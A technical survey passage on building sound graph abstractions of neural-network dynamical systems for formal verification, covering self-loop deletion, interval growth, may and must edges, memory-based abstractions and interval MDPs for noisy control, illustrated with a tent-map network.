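The graph without the loop is no longer sound in the sense used so far. The run from 1/6 spends four consecutive time points in L₂, and no path in the new graph stays there that long. Checking the new graph would also give the false result that every run from L₂ is in M after one step. The deletion is safe only for properties that do not depend on how long a run stays in a cell, such as "M is eventually reached" or "the run avoids the obstacle until it reaches the goal". The specification language that Peper and colleagues use also has an operator for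 "at the next step", and formulas with this operator must be checked on the graph with its original loops.

On the mountain car with 100 divisions, deleting self-loops raised the share of proved cells from 83.6% to 89.5%. For a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, it raised the share from 19.2% to only 19.6% with box enclosures, but from 19.5% to 40.1% with tighter polytopes. The gain with boxes was probably small because loose boxes also create cycles through two or more cells, which remain after the self-loops are deleted.

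### How a reachable interval grows

Long horizons cause a different problem for safety proofs. Each step can add cells that no run reaches, and the next step starts from those cells too.

Suppose the cells that paths can occupy at step t span an interval of width W(t). The network maps it to an interval of width at most K·W(t), where K is the Lipschitz constant. The enclosures may be too wide, and we write e for the verifier's slack, the largest overshoot at the lower end plus the largest at the upper end. Finally, edges lead to whole cells, which can push each end out by up to one cell width w. Together:

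W(t + 1) ≤ K·W(t) + e + 2w

Applying this t times gives, for K other than 1,

W(t) ≤ Kᵗ·W(0) + (e + 2w)(Kᵗ − 1)/(K − 1)

and for K = 1,

W(t) ≤ W(0) + t(e + 2w)

If K is below 1, the network pulls states together faster than rounding spreads them out, and the bound approaches (e + 2w)/(1 − K). With K = 0.8 and no slack, this limit is ten cell widths, however long the horizon. At K = 1, again with no slack, the bound grows by two cell widths per step, and above 1 it grows exponentially.

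For the tent network, K is 1.2. With w = 1/30, the switching point 0.5 lies on a border between cells, so linear bounds are exact everywhere and e = 0. After ten steps the rounding term alone is

(2/30)(1.2¹⁰ − 1)/0.2 ≈ 1.73

The bound is useless because the whole domain has width 1. Following the paths in the graph gives far better results. The table shows the widths along these paths, starting from the cell [1/6, 1/5). Widths are measured in cells, and the domain is 30 cells wide.

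| Step | Exact set of reachable states | Cells reached in the graph | Bound from the recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 7 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 9 | 17.4 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 7 | 22.8 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 6 | 37.3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 6 | 58.1 |

The difference arises because runs that enter M stay there. The map sends all of M into [0.4, 0.6], so once the paths are in M, they can occupy only the few cells that intersect this interval. The recurrence does not account for this because it uses only the steepest slope. The tent map stretches each half of M by a factor of 1.2, but it also folds one half onto the other. In general, runs that enter an invariant set inside the safe region stay safe from then on, however long the horizon is. A graph search finds such a set without any extra procedure, because it stops when no edge leads to a new cell.

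If nothing traps the runs, the cells must be smaller to offset the growth of the rounding term. With K = 1.2, keeping that term below 0.1 takes 520 cells for ten steps and 3,734 for twenty. With three state variables, each divided as finely, the totals are about 141 million and 52 billion cells.

For a fixed horizon, though, the excess vanishes as w and e go to zero. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove a corresponding result for noisy systems. In their example, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to a single variable at each step. The true probability that the variable stays between −1 and 1 for ten steps is 98.8%. Cells of width 0.1 guarantee a probability of at least 75.1%, and cells of width 0.02 guarantee at least 97.5%.

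### The wrapping effect and continuous time

With several variables, K has to measure the largest change in any one coordinate, because the enclosures are boxes. This can turn a shrinking system into a growing bound. One of the test systems of Peper and colleagues moves the offset (p, q) from a resting point to

(0.8p − 0.3q, 0.3p + 0.8q)

Each step rotates the offset and shortens it by about 15%. But a rotated square needs a larger box around it, here with sides 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 times as long as the square's. Boxing at every step for ten steps multiplies the side by 2.6, while the true distances shrink to a fifth. Researchers call this the wrapping effect. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) describes it as more pronounced when the dynamics are a network, and replaces boxes with polytopes whose shape adapts to the system. A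 graph with small cells also limits this effect, because many small boxes together can follow a tilted shape. With 10,000 cells, the box-based graph for this system proved convergence for 93.1% of the cells where it holds.

*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) proves a continuous-time version of the recurrence for systems with a neural controller. The initial width grows by a factor of at most exp(ct), where c is the expansion rate, and the verifier's error is multiplied by a factor proportional to (exp(ct) − 1)/c. These two expressions correspond to Kᵗ and (Kᵗ − 1)/(K − 1). If c is negative, the contribution of the initial width decays to zero. The bound has no rounding term because the method follows boxes without a fixed grid.

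Their algorithm uses the theorem to decide where and when to split boxes. It estimates how wide each box will be at the end of a control interval. If the estimate exceeds a limit, the algorithm goes back to the start of the interval and halves the box in every direction. The smaller boxes can reuse the linear bounds computed for the larger one, so splitting reduces the first term of the error without another call to the verifier. On one benchmark, the algorithm improved accuracy by 33% in a quarter of the time that leading partitioning methods took.

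Another way to avoid repeated rounding is to compute several steps at once, as Everett and colleagues suggest, for instance by unrolling them into one deeper network.

### How slack shrinks with the cell

Rounding adds at most 2w per step, so tighter verification matters only while e is comparable to w or larger. How e depends on w varies with the cell and the activation function.

Inside a single activation region, linear bounds are exact and e is 0 at every cell size.

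If a cell crosses a boundary between regions, at least one neuron is undecided. If that neuron's input ranges from l to u, the triangle around its ReLU graph has height −lu/(u − l), which is at most a quarter of the range. The range is proportional to the cell width, so the slack is too. In the tent network, a cell of width w centred on 0.5 has e = 0.6w if the verifier uses slope 0 or 1. For w = 1/3, this gives the overshoot of 0.2 found for M. Using smaller cells never reduces e/w for such a cell, but it reduces the share of cells that cross a boundary. That share is proportional to w because a boundary has one dimension fewer than the state space.

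The triangle's area shrinks with the square of the range, faster than its height does. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses this area, −lu/2, as a score when it replaces exact ReLU graphs with triangles to keep its sets simple.

For smooth activations such as tanh, the slack in each neuron is proportional to w². Over a range of length r, a smooth curve differs from the straight line through its ends by at most r²/8 times its largest second derivative. For tanh, the difference is less than 0.1r². Halving the cell width therefore divides the slack by about four, and e/w goes to zero everywhere as the cells shrink. However, large weights can make the ranges wide at the initial cell size.

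Interval propagation is the exception, with a slack of 2.4w to the right of 0.5 in the tent network. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) shows that it is the special case of linear bounds in which every line is flat. Flat lines fit a sloping curve badly at any scale.

### Counting edges

The same quantities determine the size of the graph. In each coordinate, the enclosure of a cell has a width of at most Kw + e, or K + e/w cells. An interval of that length can touch at most ⌈K + e/w⌉ + 1 cells, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With n state variables, a cell therefore has up to

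(⌈K + e/w⌉ + 1)ⁿ

successors. The number of cells is about w⁻ⁿ for a domain with sides of length 1.

The average number of successors per cell is lower than the worst case. *Optimized State Space Grids for Abstractions* (Weber, Rungger and Reissig, 2017) derives the expected number, assuming that enclosures fall at random positions relative to the grid. For one variable, the formula reduces to 1 + K + e/w. The 30-cell tent graph has 66 edges, or 2.2 per cell, which exactly matches the formula's value of 1 + 1.2. For the rotating system above, the worst case is 3² = 9 and the expected number is 2.1² ≈ 4.4. Peper and colleagues counted a maximum of 9 and a mean of 4.07.

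If e shrinks at least as fast as w, the number of successors per cell stays bounded, and halving the cell width in a three-variable model multiplies the number of edges by about 8. If part of e does not shrink, for example because the noise has a fixed size, each cell also gains successors, and the factor approaches 64.

Weber and colleagues tested their prediction on a double pendulum with four state variables and five possible control inputs. A grid with 118 divisions per variable had 194 million cells and 55.7 billion transitions, compared with the 54.6 billion transitions the formula had predicted. This was about 57 transitions for each cell and input. Building the graph took two and a half hours and 206 GB of memory.

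The next grid used cells of the same volume but a different shape. Width in one variable can spread into others within a step, so it helps to make cells narrow in the variables that strongly influence the others. The optimised cells were narrower in the outer pendulum's angle and wider in both speeds. The number of transitions fell by 46%, to 30.3 billion. The control problem also became solvable, whereas spurious transitions had made it unsolvable on the first grid.

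### Keeping a record of past cells

None of these graphs records how a path reached its current cell. In a graph with memory, each node is the sequence of the last l cells visited, not just the current cell. *Comparing Asynchronous l-Complete Approximations and Quotient Based Abstractions* (Schmuck, Tabuada and Raisch, 2015) explains this construction, called an l-complete approximation, as a game of dominoes. Each domino is a sequence of l + 1 cells that some run visits in a row. One domino may follow another if its first l cells match the last l cells of the one before. Every run produces a legal chain, and a longer memory can remove chains but never add any.

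For l = 1, the dominoes are pairs of cells, and they form the ordinary graph with only real edges. In the tent example, L₂L₂ is a domino and can follow itself forever. Memories of two and three cells fail in the same way, because the run from 1/6 visits L₂ four times in a row. No run visits it five times in a row, so with l = 4 there is no domino L₂L₂L₂L₂L₂. Every chain that enters L₂ then leaves within four steps, so we can prove from the graph that M is reached, with the exact time limit.

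This graph needs 16 nodes, one for each sequence of four cells that occurs, plus some for the first three steps of a run. That is fewer than the 30 cells of the uniform grid, but only L₂ needs the memory. *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems via a Cantor-Kantorovich metric* (2024) lets the length of the memory vary between regions. Here, counting consecutive visits to L₂ is enough, which takes four nodes for L₂ and one each for L₁, M and R. The four nodes represent [1/6, 1/3), [0.2, 1/3), [0.24, 1/3) and [0.288, 1/3), the same sets that justified deleting the self-loop. The seven-node graph keeps the number of steps correct, which deletion does not, so it remains sound for every property.

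Soundness depends on how one finds the possible sequences of cells. With a network verifier, we can enclose the states reachable along each sequence and discard the sequence only if an enclosure is empty. *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems* (Banse, Romao and colleagues, 2022) instead collects sequences from simulated runs and assumes in its proofs that the resulting probabilities are exact. This method suits systems with unknown equations, but it can miss rare sequences.

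Banse and colleagues also show that a longer memory makes a model arbitrarily precise when the dynamics are continuous on a closed, bounded state space and any two runs that visit the same cells forever converge to each other. The tent network fails the second condition. All runs in M produce the sequence M, M, M, …, yet the network keeps pushing nearby states apart until the fold brings them back. Memory solves the problem in L₂, but locating a run within M requires dividing M into smaller cells.

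Adding memory to larger graphs can also greatly increase their size, because each additional remembered cell can multiply the number of nodes by the average number of successors. For the rotating system, with about four successors per cell, a memory of four cells could increase the number of nodes from 10,000 to more than 600,000.

Memory is not always the better choice. Schmuck and colleagues compared l-complete approximations with abstractions built directly from cells, and found that either can be tighter, depending on the system. The l-complete method was designed for systems that can be observed only through a sequence of symbols. *On Abstraction-Based Controller Design With Output Feedback* (2020) recommends it for those systems, and gives another construction that is tighter when the state dynamics are known, as they are for a trained network. The domino rule also requires deterministic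 dynamics. With noise, the past no longer restricts the future in the same way, so *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators* (2025) develops different mathematics for that case.

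## Handwriting models: transitions that may happen and transitions that must

Yang and colleagues built the same kind of graph for networks trained on LASA, a data set of human handwriting demonstrations for 30 shapes. They trained one network on the shape "Angle" and another on "P shape". Each has 20 hidden neurons, compared with two in the tent network. Both are extreme learning machines, which have one hidden layer and fixed random input weights, so training only fits the output weights.

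### Cells that follow sampled runs

Yang and colleagues did not use a uniform grid. They generated 20 runs from random starting states and then halved the working zone repeatedly, always cutting the cell with the longest side. They kept a cut only if it raised the Shannon entropy of the partition by at least a set threshold. The entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of all sampled states that lie in cell i. It is highest when every cell holds the same number of samples. Suppose a cell holds a share p of the samples, and a cut puts a fraction r of them in one half. The cut then raises H by

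p · (−r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r))

The bracket is at most 1, which it reaches for an even split, so with a threshold of 0.04, a cell holding less than 4% of the samples is never cut. A cell with 10% of the samples is cut if they divide evenly, which raises H by 0.1, but not if 99% of them fall in one half, which raises H by only 0.008. After a rejected cut the cell is final, even if a second cut would have separated the samples well. (The threshold is printed in the paper as 4 × e⁻², but is probably meant to be 0.04, the value in the follow-up.) The Angle model ended up with 28 cells and the P-shape model with 27.

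Samples are denser where runs move slowly, so the cells are small there and large in regions that few runs visit. This cannot make the graph unsound, because the samples only determine the cell borders and a verifier computes the edges. But the rule does not account for the width of the enclosures. A large cell with few samples can have a loose enclosure that overlaps many other cells. Each overlap adds an edge, and a proof about all paths must cover every edge.

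Yang and colleagues used the NNV toolbox for the edges. They then removed some of the self-loops and checked three claims in computation tree logic (CTL), a branching-time logic in which claims are explicitly about either all paths from a node or at least one.

### A separate network for each region

Bounding the outputs of a large network is slow, so *Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems* (Yang, Mo and Xiang, 2024) replaced the single network with several small ones. Each has 20 neurons and predicts the next state only within its own region. The idea comes from *A Data-Driven Hybrid Automaton Framework to Modeling Complex Dynamical Systems* (Yang, Mo and Xiang, 2023), which trained one small network for each cell of a uniform grid.

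The entropy rule now sets the regions, and it produced 37 for the LASA shape "MultiModels₂". A merging step then trained a trial network on the combined data of two regions and merged them if the network's error stayed below 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which left 12 regions. For the abstraction, applying the entropy rule again to 400 random runs of the finished model, each 400 steps long, gave 11 cells. The regions determine which network applies, and the cells become the nodes of the graph.

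A cell can overlap several regions. Its enclosure is then a union, with one piece for each overlapping region, computed with that region's network:

E(Q) = E₁(Q ∩ P₁) ∪ E₂(Q ∩ P₂) ∪ …

Neighbouring networks may give different outputs on their common border, so the model can jump there. The union is still sound because each piece covers its own part of the cell.

The comparison was a single network with 200 neurons:

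| Shape | Training time, local networks (ms) | Training time, single network (ms) | Error, local networks (10⁻⁵) | Error, single network (10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khamesh | 0.71 | 14.81 | 0.347 | 0.092 |
| LShape | 0.78 | 38.41 | 0.375 | 0.084 |
| MultiModels₁ | 0.56 | 20.81 | 0.286 | 0.055 |
| MultiModels₂ | 0.62 | 26.61 | 0.289 | 0.075 |

The local networks trained 21 to 49 times as fast, but their errors were 3.8 to 5.2 times as large. The tables do not include verification times, although reducing the computation needed for verification was a main reason for the design. The design plausibly helps, since each query involves at most 20 undecided neurons instead of 200, but a cell that overlaps five regions needs five queries.

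### Edges that every state takes

What the CTL checks establish depends on the kind of edge behind them. All edges so far have been may edges, which stay in the graph because the verifier could not rule them out. A must edge from C to D is one that every state of C provably takes. A deterministic network gives each state exactly one successor, so an edge is a must edge exactly when the enclosure lies inside the target cell:

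E(C) ⊆ D

In the three-cell graph of the tent network, the enclosure of M is [0.4, 0.6], which lies inside M, so the edge from M to itself is a must edge. The other four edges are not must edges. From L, for example, 0.1 moves to 0.12, which is in L, while 0.3 moves to 0.36, which is in M. Loose bounds can prevent the verifier from identifying a must edge. For example, with slope 0 or 1, the enclosure of M is [0.4, 0.8], and the verifier can no longer prove that every state in M stays there.

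Smaller cells can also hide a must edge. The 30-cell graph of the tent network has no must edges between single cells, because every successor set is 1.2 times as wide as a cell. M now consists of ten cells, each with several possible successors. All those successors lie in M, so each of the ten cells has a must edge to their union. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* calls such edges "hyper must" transitions.

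For a deterministic network, these edges require no extra computation. If the enclosure of C stays within the domain, every state of C moves to one of C's may successors, so C has a must edge into their union. The 30-cell graph was therefore enough to prove that runs from L₂ reach M, although no single edge was certain.

### Three possible verdicts

A graph with both kinds of edges is called a modal transition system. *Expressiveness and Completeness in Abstraction* (2012) cites work on such systems going back to *A Modal Process Logic* (1988). Model checking on a modal transition system can return true, false or unknown. *Abstract Model Repair* (2015) gives the rules for CTL. They use may edges to prove claims about all paths and to refute claims that some path exists. They use must edges to prove that some path exists and to refute claims about all paths. *Scalable Verification of Strategy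 Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) proves, for a logic about the strategies of several players, that every true or false result also holds for the original system.

Ordinary model checkers know nothing of the third value. When they search a graph that has only may edges, they answer true or false, and the user has to know which answers to trust:

| Claim | Verdict on the may graph | Holds for the network? |
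|---|---|---|
| All paths have the property | true | yes |
| All paths have the property | false | unknown |
| Some path has the property | true | unknown |
| Some path has the property | false | yes |

The tent graph with the loose enclosure [0.4, 0.8] shows both failures. Because it has a spurious edge from M to R, a model checker reports that some path from M reaches R and that not all paths from M stay in M, and both results are false for the network.

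A may graph can still give a definite "no" if every path violates the property, because this is also a claim about all paths. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* uses this to sort its cells into those whose states are certain to satisfy the property, those whose states can never satisfy it, and those that are undecided.

### The handwriting claims

The two papers report six verdicts. The table's caption gives the Angle model's starting cell as P27, but the text gives it as P28.

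| Model and starting cell | Claim | Reported verdict | Established for the network? | If one-step successor sets were exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle, P27 | Some path reaches P12 | true | no | not in general |
| Angle, P27 | On all paths, the next cell is P25 | true | only under two conditions | under the same conditions |
| P shape, P26 | Some path reaches P16 | true | no | not in general |
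| MultiModels₂, Q9 | Some path reaches Q2 | true | no | not in general |
| MultiModels₂, Q9 | On all paths, the next cell is Q4 | false | no | yes |
| MultiModels₂, Q9 | Some path goes through Q6 and directly on to Q7 | true | no | not in general |

Only the second claim has a form whose verdict carries over. It amounts to a must edge from P27 to P25, and the verdict holds only if the enclosure stays in the working zone and P27 originally had no self-loop. The graph can miss exceptions to both conditions. The zone has no "out" node, so part of the enclosure could lie outside it without producing an edge. If Yang and colleagues removed a self-loop from P27, some states stay in P27 for at least one more step, and the claim about the next cell is false.

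The printed P-shape formula is weaker than the paper's explanation, which is that a path is in P4 and then in P16. The formula requires some path to eventually satisfy "P4 until P16". In CTL, any path that is in P16 satisfies "P4 until P16", whether or not it visited P4, so the whole formula only requires that some path reaches P16. The last MultiModels₂ formula is unclear. As printed, it seems to require the path to start in Q6, which is impossible from Q9, and the explanation in the text refers to different cells. The table above gives the most natural reading.

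With exact successor sets, every edge would be real, meaning that at least one state takes it. That would settle the fifth claim, since an edge from Q9 to a cell other than Q4 would then mean that some state in Q9 makes that transition. Longer paths could still be spurious, even though all their edges would be real.

A real run is certain to follow a path if the path's first edge is real and all later edges are must edges. Another kind of edge, which *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* attributes to Ball and colleagues, helps at the start of the path. It requires every state in the target D to have a predecessor in the source C, or D ⊆ f(C). In the tent network, R has such an edge to L, because f(R) = [0, 0.4] covers all of L. Some state in L moves to M, that state has a predecessor in R, and every state in M stays there. So a real run follows the path R, L, M, M,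 …

A simulated run from P27 that enters P12 is a simpler proof of the first claim, apart from rounding error, and requires no graph. If the network has no control input, each starting state has exactly one run, so "some path" can only mean "from some state in the starting cell", and testing is good at finding such states. The graph is needed for claims about every state, and the two papers contain only two such claims.

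### Self-loops removed on the evidence of samples

Yang and colleagues wanted to keep a self-loop only if its cell contains an invariant set, and to delete loops that arise merely because the time step is short. Deleting these loops makes the graph much easier to read, because the remaining arrows show the order in which a stroke passes through the cells. It also removes paths that block proofs of progress by staying in one cell forever.

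Their rule counts how many states of each sampled run lie in the cell, with a threshold of n = 100. It assumes that if a cell contains no invariant set, no sampled run has more than n states in it. Under this assumption, a run with more than n states in the cell implies an invariant set, which justifies keeping the loop. Deleting a loop requires the converse, that a cell contains no invariant set if no sampled run has more than n states in it, and samples cannot prove this.

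The tent network provides a counterexample. The cell L₁ = [0, 1/6) contains the fixed point 0, so its self-loop is correct. In every other run from L₁, the distance from 0 grows by a factor of 1.2 per step until the run leaves the cell. A run has more than 100 states in L₁ only if it enters below about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the chance that any of 20 random runs does so is less than one in ten million. The rule would therefore delete the loop, and the resulting graph would wrongly imply that every run reaches M, although the run from 0 never does. Only one state of L₁ is affected here, but 20 runs could also miss a small region that traps every run that enters it.

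Peper and colleagues also use a sampling rule, but theirs has a quantified guarantee. It starts N runs at random states of the cell and deletes the loop if all of them leave within K steps. With confidence 1 − γ, the share of states whose runs leave within K steps is at least γ^(1/N). They used 469 runs of up to 50 steps for each cell, which gives 99% confidence in a share of at least 99%. Twenty runs, even if they all started in the same cell, would guarantee only 79% at this confidence. Even with 469 runs, the remaining 1% of states can contain a fixed point, so neither rule is sound.

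The verifier can make some of these decisions with certainty. If the self-loop is a must edge, no run ever leaves, so the loop has to stay. If the repeated intersection used for L₂ ends in the empty set, the loop can be removed, subject to the same restriction on properties about the next step. All other loops should stay.

An abstraction can also keep a loop and still rule out runs that stay in it forever. *Solving Two-Player Games under Progress Assumptions* (2023) adds assumptions to the graph under which a run must eventually make progress, and the model checker ignores paths that violate them. This removes no edges, so claims about the next step remain correct. The progress assumption still needs a proof, such as the empty intersection.

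Another approach ignores steps within a cell from the start. *Robust Stutter Bisimulation for Abstraction and Controller Synthesis with Disturbance* (2022) does this for temporal logic without the "next" operator. *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (2025) looks for partitions in which all states of a cell can go on to the same cells. All four verdicts would carry over from such a graph for claims that do not use "next". The method generalises from sampled transitions and worked on many standard benchmarks, but not every system has a finite partition of this kind.

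### From the network to the real system

Even a sound graph describes only the network. In their Proposition 1, Yang and colleagues give a condition under which a must edge also holds for the system that supplied the data. Let g be the true dynamics, and suppose the network's error is at most ε everywhere in C:

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε

If the enclosure of C lies inside D and is at least ε away from D's border in every coordinate, then g also moves every state of C into D. This is because g(x) is within ε of f(x), and f(x) is at least ε from the border.

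In the tent network, the enclosure [0.4, 0.6] for M lies 1/15 inside the cell's border on each side. M is therefore an invariant set of every real system that differs from the network by less than 1/15 on M. The error does not build up, however many steps the system takes, because the real state is still inside M after each step and the same bound applies again.

The proposition covers only must edges. Proofs about all paths depend on the absence of certain edges, and a small model error can mean that the real system makes a transition the graph lacks. With ε = 0.05, a state near 0 could move to −0.05, so the proof that runs stay between 0 and 1 no longer holds for the real system. Widening every enclosure by ε before drawing the edges makes the whole may graph sound for g, but it adds edges.

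For handwriting, ε is hard to find. Yang and colleagues report no value for either shape, and people don't repeat a stroke exactly. If two recorded movements continue differently from the same state, no single function g describes both, and ε has to be at least half the distance between the two next states.

### Must edges learned from data

Later work uses guaranteed transitions for systems whose equations are unknown. Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions*, consider dynamics of the form f(x, u) plus noise, where the noise always lies between known limits l and h. They do not train a network. They assume a known Lipschitz constant K, so that each recorded move from xᵢ to xᵢ⁺ bounds f at every other state x under the same control input:

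xᵢ⁺ − K‖xᵢ − x‖ − h ≤ f(x, u) ≤ xᵢ⁺ + K‖xᵢ − x‖ − l

The tightest of these bounds give two sets for each cell and input. The outer set contains every state the system could reach from the cell. The inner set contains only states the system can reach from every state of the cell, given suitable noise. Cells that overlap the outer set become "may" successors, and cells that lie entirely inside the inner set become guaranteed successors.

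With noise, "guaranteed" has a weaker meaning than for a deterministic network. Each state of the source can move to the target, but it need not do so at the next step. One cell can therefore have several guaranteed successors. Suppose we add noise between −0.3 and 0.3 to the tent network and halve M at 0.5. From the left half, f lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The outer set is [0.1, 0.9], and the inner set is

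[0.6 − 0.3, 0.4 + 0.3] = [0.3, 0.7]

which contains both halves of M. If the noise is uniform, every state in the left half has a 28% chance of moving to the right half at each step. The self-loop on the left half is real, but the probability of following it forever is zero. Sağlam and colleagues record this in the graph by marking guaranteed edges as "fair": a path that visits the source infinitely often must also take each fair edge infinitely often. This is a progress assumption of the kind that could replace the deletion of self-loops, and here the bounds on the data justify it.

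As more samples arrive, the outer sets shrink and the inner sets grow, so the set of cells from which a controller can succeed never gets smaller. The algorithm therefore updates its earlier solution instead of starting again. These results all depend on the assumed constant K. If K is too small, the inner sets may contain states that the system cannot reach.

Computing backward from a target gives the same two kinds of set. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses inner sets of states that must reach a goal and outer sets of states that may reach an obstacle.

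## A noisy car model: probability intervals and uneven cells

The noise added to the tent network above stayed between −0.3 and 0.3. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the next state can land anywhere. A graph of possible transitions would then have an edge from every cell to every other cell, and we could prove almost nothing with it. The edges differ only in their probabilities, so the abstraction has to record them.

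Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, built such an abstraction for models of the form

xₖ₊₁ = fₐ(xₖ) + vₖ

where vₖ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and the action a selects one of several trained networks. Each network can describe the same system under a different feedback controller, so choosing an action means choosing a controller. In their main example, a car has seven controllers that steer it to different headings, and it must get past an obstacle and reach a goal region.

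The probability of moving from cell C to cell D depends on where in C the state is. Each edge therefore has a lower and an upper bound on this probability that hold for every state in C. A graph with such edges and a choice of actions is an interval Markov decision process. A simpler method gives each edge a single probability, computed from one representative point of C. Laurenti and Lahijanian note that this method's error generally grows in proportion to the number of steps and that its bounds are usually looser.

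If the noise shrinks to zero, the intervals become the edges described in the handwriting section. An enclosure inside D gives [1, 1], a must transition. One that partly overlaps D gives [0, 1], a may transition, and one that misses D gives [0, 0].

### From an enclosure to a probability interval

The noise in different variables may be correlated, and then the probability of landing in a box has no simple formula. Adams and colleagues avoid this by changing coordinates. They write the noise's covariance matrix as VΛVᵀ, where Λ is diagonal, and use

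z = Λ^(−1/2) Vᵀ x

The matrix Vᵀ turns the axes to directions in which the noise is uncorrelated, and Λ^(−1/2) divides each new coordinate by the standard deviation of its noise. For two variables x and y, each with variance 1 and with covariance 0.8, the new coordinates are (x + y)/√3.6 and (x − y)/√0.4. The noise components in the new coordinates are independent, and each has standard deviation 1.

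The grid is aligned with the new coordinates, so correlated noise gives cells that are tilted in the original ones. This can be awkward because every cell must lie entirely inside or entirely outside each goal and obstacle. The problem doesn't arise in the case studies, where the noise is uncorrelated and the change of coordinates only rescales the axes.

The next step is to enclose the successor set, here the set of next states before noise. Linear bound propagation gives two linear functions that bound the network's output from below and above. At each corner of the cell, the values of these two functions span a box. The enclosure is the convex hull of these boxes, the smallest convex set that contains them all. The corners are enough because a linear function's value anywhere in the cell is a weighted average of its corner values.

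If the next state before noise is m, the probability of landing in a target box with sides from aᵢ to bᵢ is

g(m) = ∏ ½ [erf((mᵢ − aᵢ)/√2) − erf((mᵢ − bᵢ)/√2)]

where erf is the error function and the product runs over the coordinates. Each factor falls as mᵢ moves away from the middle of the target's side. If we put a box around the enclosure, the upper probability is therefore g at the point of the box nearest to the target's centre, coordinate by coordinate, and the lower probability is g at the farthest point.

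The tent network shows the calculation in one dimension. Suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The enclosure of M is [0.4, 0.6]. Its nearest point to the middle of M is the middle itself, 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.904 of landing in M again. The farthest points, 0.4 and 0.6, give 0.744.

| Target | Lower probability | Farthest point | Upper probability | Nearest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
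| L | 0.004 | 0.6 | 0.252 | 0.4 |
| M | 0.744 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.904 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.004 | 0.4 | 0.252 | 0.6 |

The probability of leaving the domain is below 0.0001. In the noisy model, a loose enclosure widens the probability intervals instead of adding edges. With the enclosure [0.4, 0.8] from plain linear bounds, the lower bound on the probability of staying in M falls from 0.744 to 0.091.

With 10,000 cells and seven actions, the car model has about 700 million intervals. To save time, Adams and colleagues group targets that lie on the same side of the enclosure, because these share their nearest and farthest points. They use the tighter convex hull only for the lower probabilities of targets that the enclosure overlaps. For these targets, the minimum is always at a corner of the hull, so checking the corners is enough.

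### Choosing controllers against a worst case

The aim is a strategy that picks an action at each step so that the car completes its task with the highest guaranteed probability. Adams and colleagues treat this as a game. The strategy picks an action, and then an imaginary adversary picks any transition probabilities that fit the intervals and sum to 1. For a task with a fixed number of steps, the guaranteed probability V comes from working backward from the last step:

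Vₖ(C) = max over a, min over t, of Σ t(D) Vₖ₊₁(D)

where t is the adversary's choice and the sum runs over all cells D.

The inner minimum can be found by sorting the cells by value, as Laurenti and Lahijanian explain, so it needs no general solver. The adversary first gives every cell its lower probability, then hands out the rest, starting with the cell that is worst for the strategy. Suppose R is an obstacle and the run is in M. The lower probabilities add up to 0.751, which leaves 0.249. Adding this to R's 0.004 brings R to its upper limit, so the run hits the obstacle with a probability of about 0.252.

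Tasks with several parts need a record of progress. Visiting two goals in either order, for example, has four stages: neither visited, only the first, only the second, and both. Each state of the game is then a pair of a cell and a stage. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) solves such games with the solver in Storm, a probabilistic model checker.

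To apply the strategy to the network, one looks up the cell containing the current state and takes the action chosen for that cell. Adams and colleagues prove that the probability of completing the task from a state x then lies between two bounds computed on the graph. Both bounds are for the same strategy, but the lower bound assumes the worst adversary and the upper bound assumes the most helpful one. A low upper bound means that this strategy is unlikely to complete the task, but another strategy may succeed. In the car example, some cells that looked hopeless on the coarse grid were certified after refinement, because better intervals led to better actions.

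The lower and upper bounds can be far apart. In the tent network, the probability of staying in M for ten steps lies between 5% (0.744¹⁰) and 37% (0.904¹⁰). The lower bound corresponds to a run that is at an end of M before every step, which is as unrealistic as the spurious paths in earlier sections.

The intervals also allow combinations of probabilities that no state has. For example, the table above allows a state in M to move to L with probability 0.004, to M with 0.904 and to R with 0.092. But only states that move to 0.6 have a probability as low as 0.004 of landing in L, and they land in R with probability 0.252, not 0.092. Laurenti and Lahijanian point out that extra constraints, such as those from the product form of g, can tighten the bounds. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) also looks for tighter abstractions.

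With Gaussian noise, a run eventually leaves any bounded region, even M, which was an invariant set of the noise-free network. The probability of staying in a bounded safe region forever is therefore zero, so Adams and colleagues use a version of linear temporal logic for finite runs.

### Which cells to split, and in which direction

Adams and colleagues start with a coarse grid and repeat three steps: compute the intervals, find the best strategy, and split a fixed number of cells. They split the cells C with the highest score

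θ(C) = (p̂(C) − p̌(C)) · Σ (P̂(B, a, C) − P̌(B, a, C))

Here p̌ and p̂ are the lower and upper probabilities of completing the task from C, and P̌ and P̂ are those of moving from B to C under action a. The sum runs over all cells B and all actions. (The paper prints the first difference the other way round, which would make every score zero or negative.)

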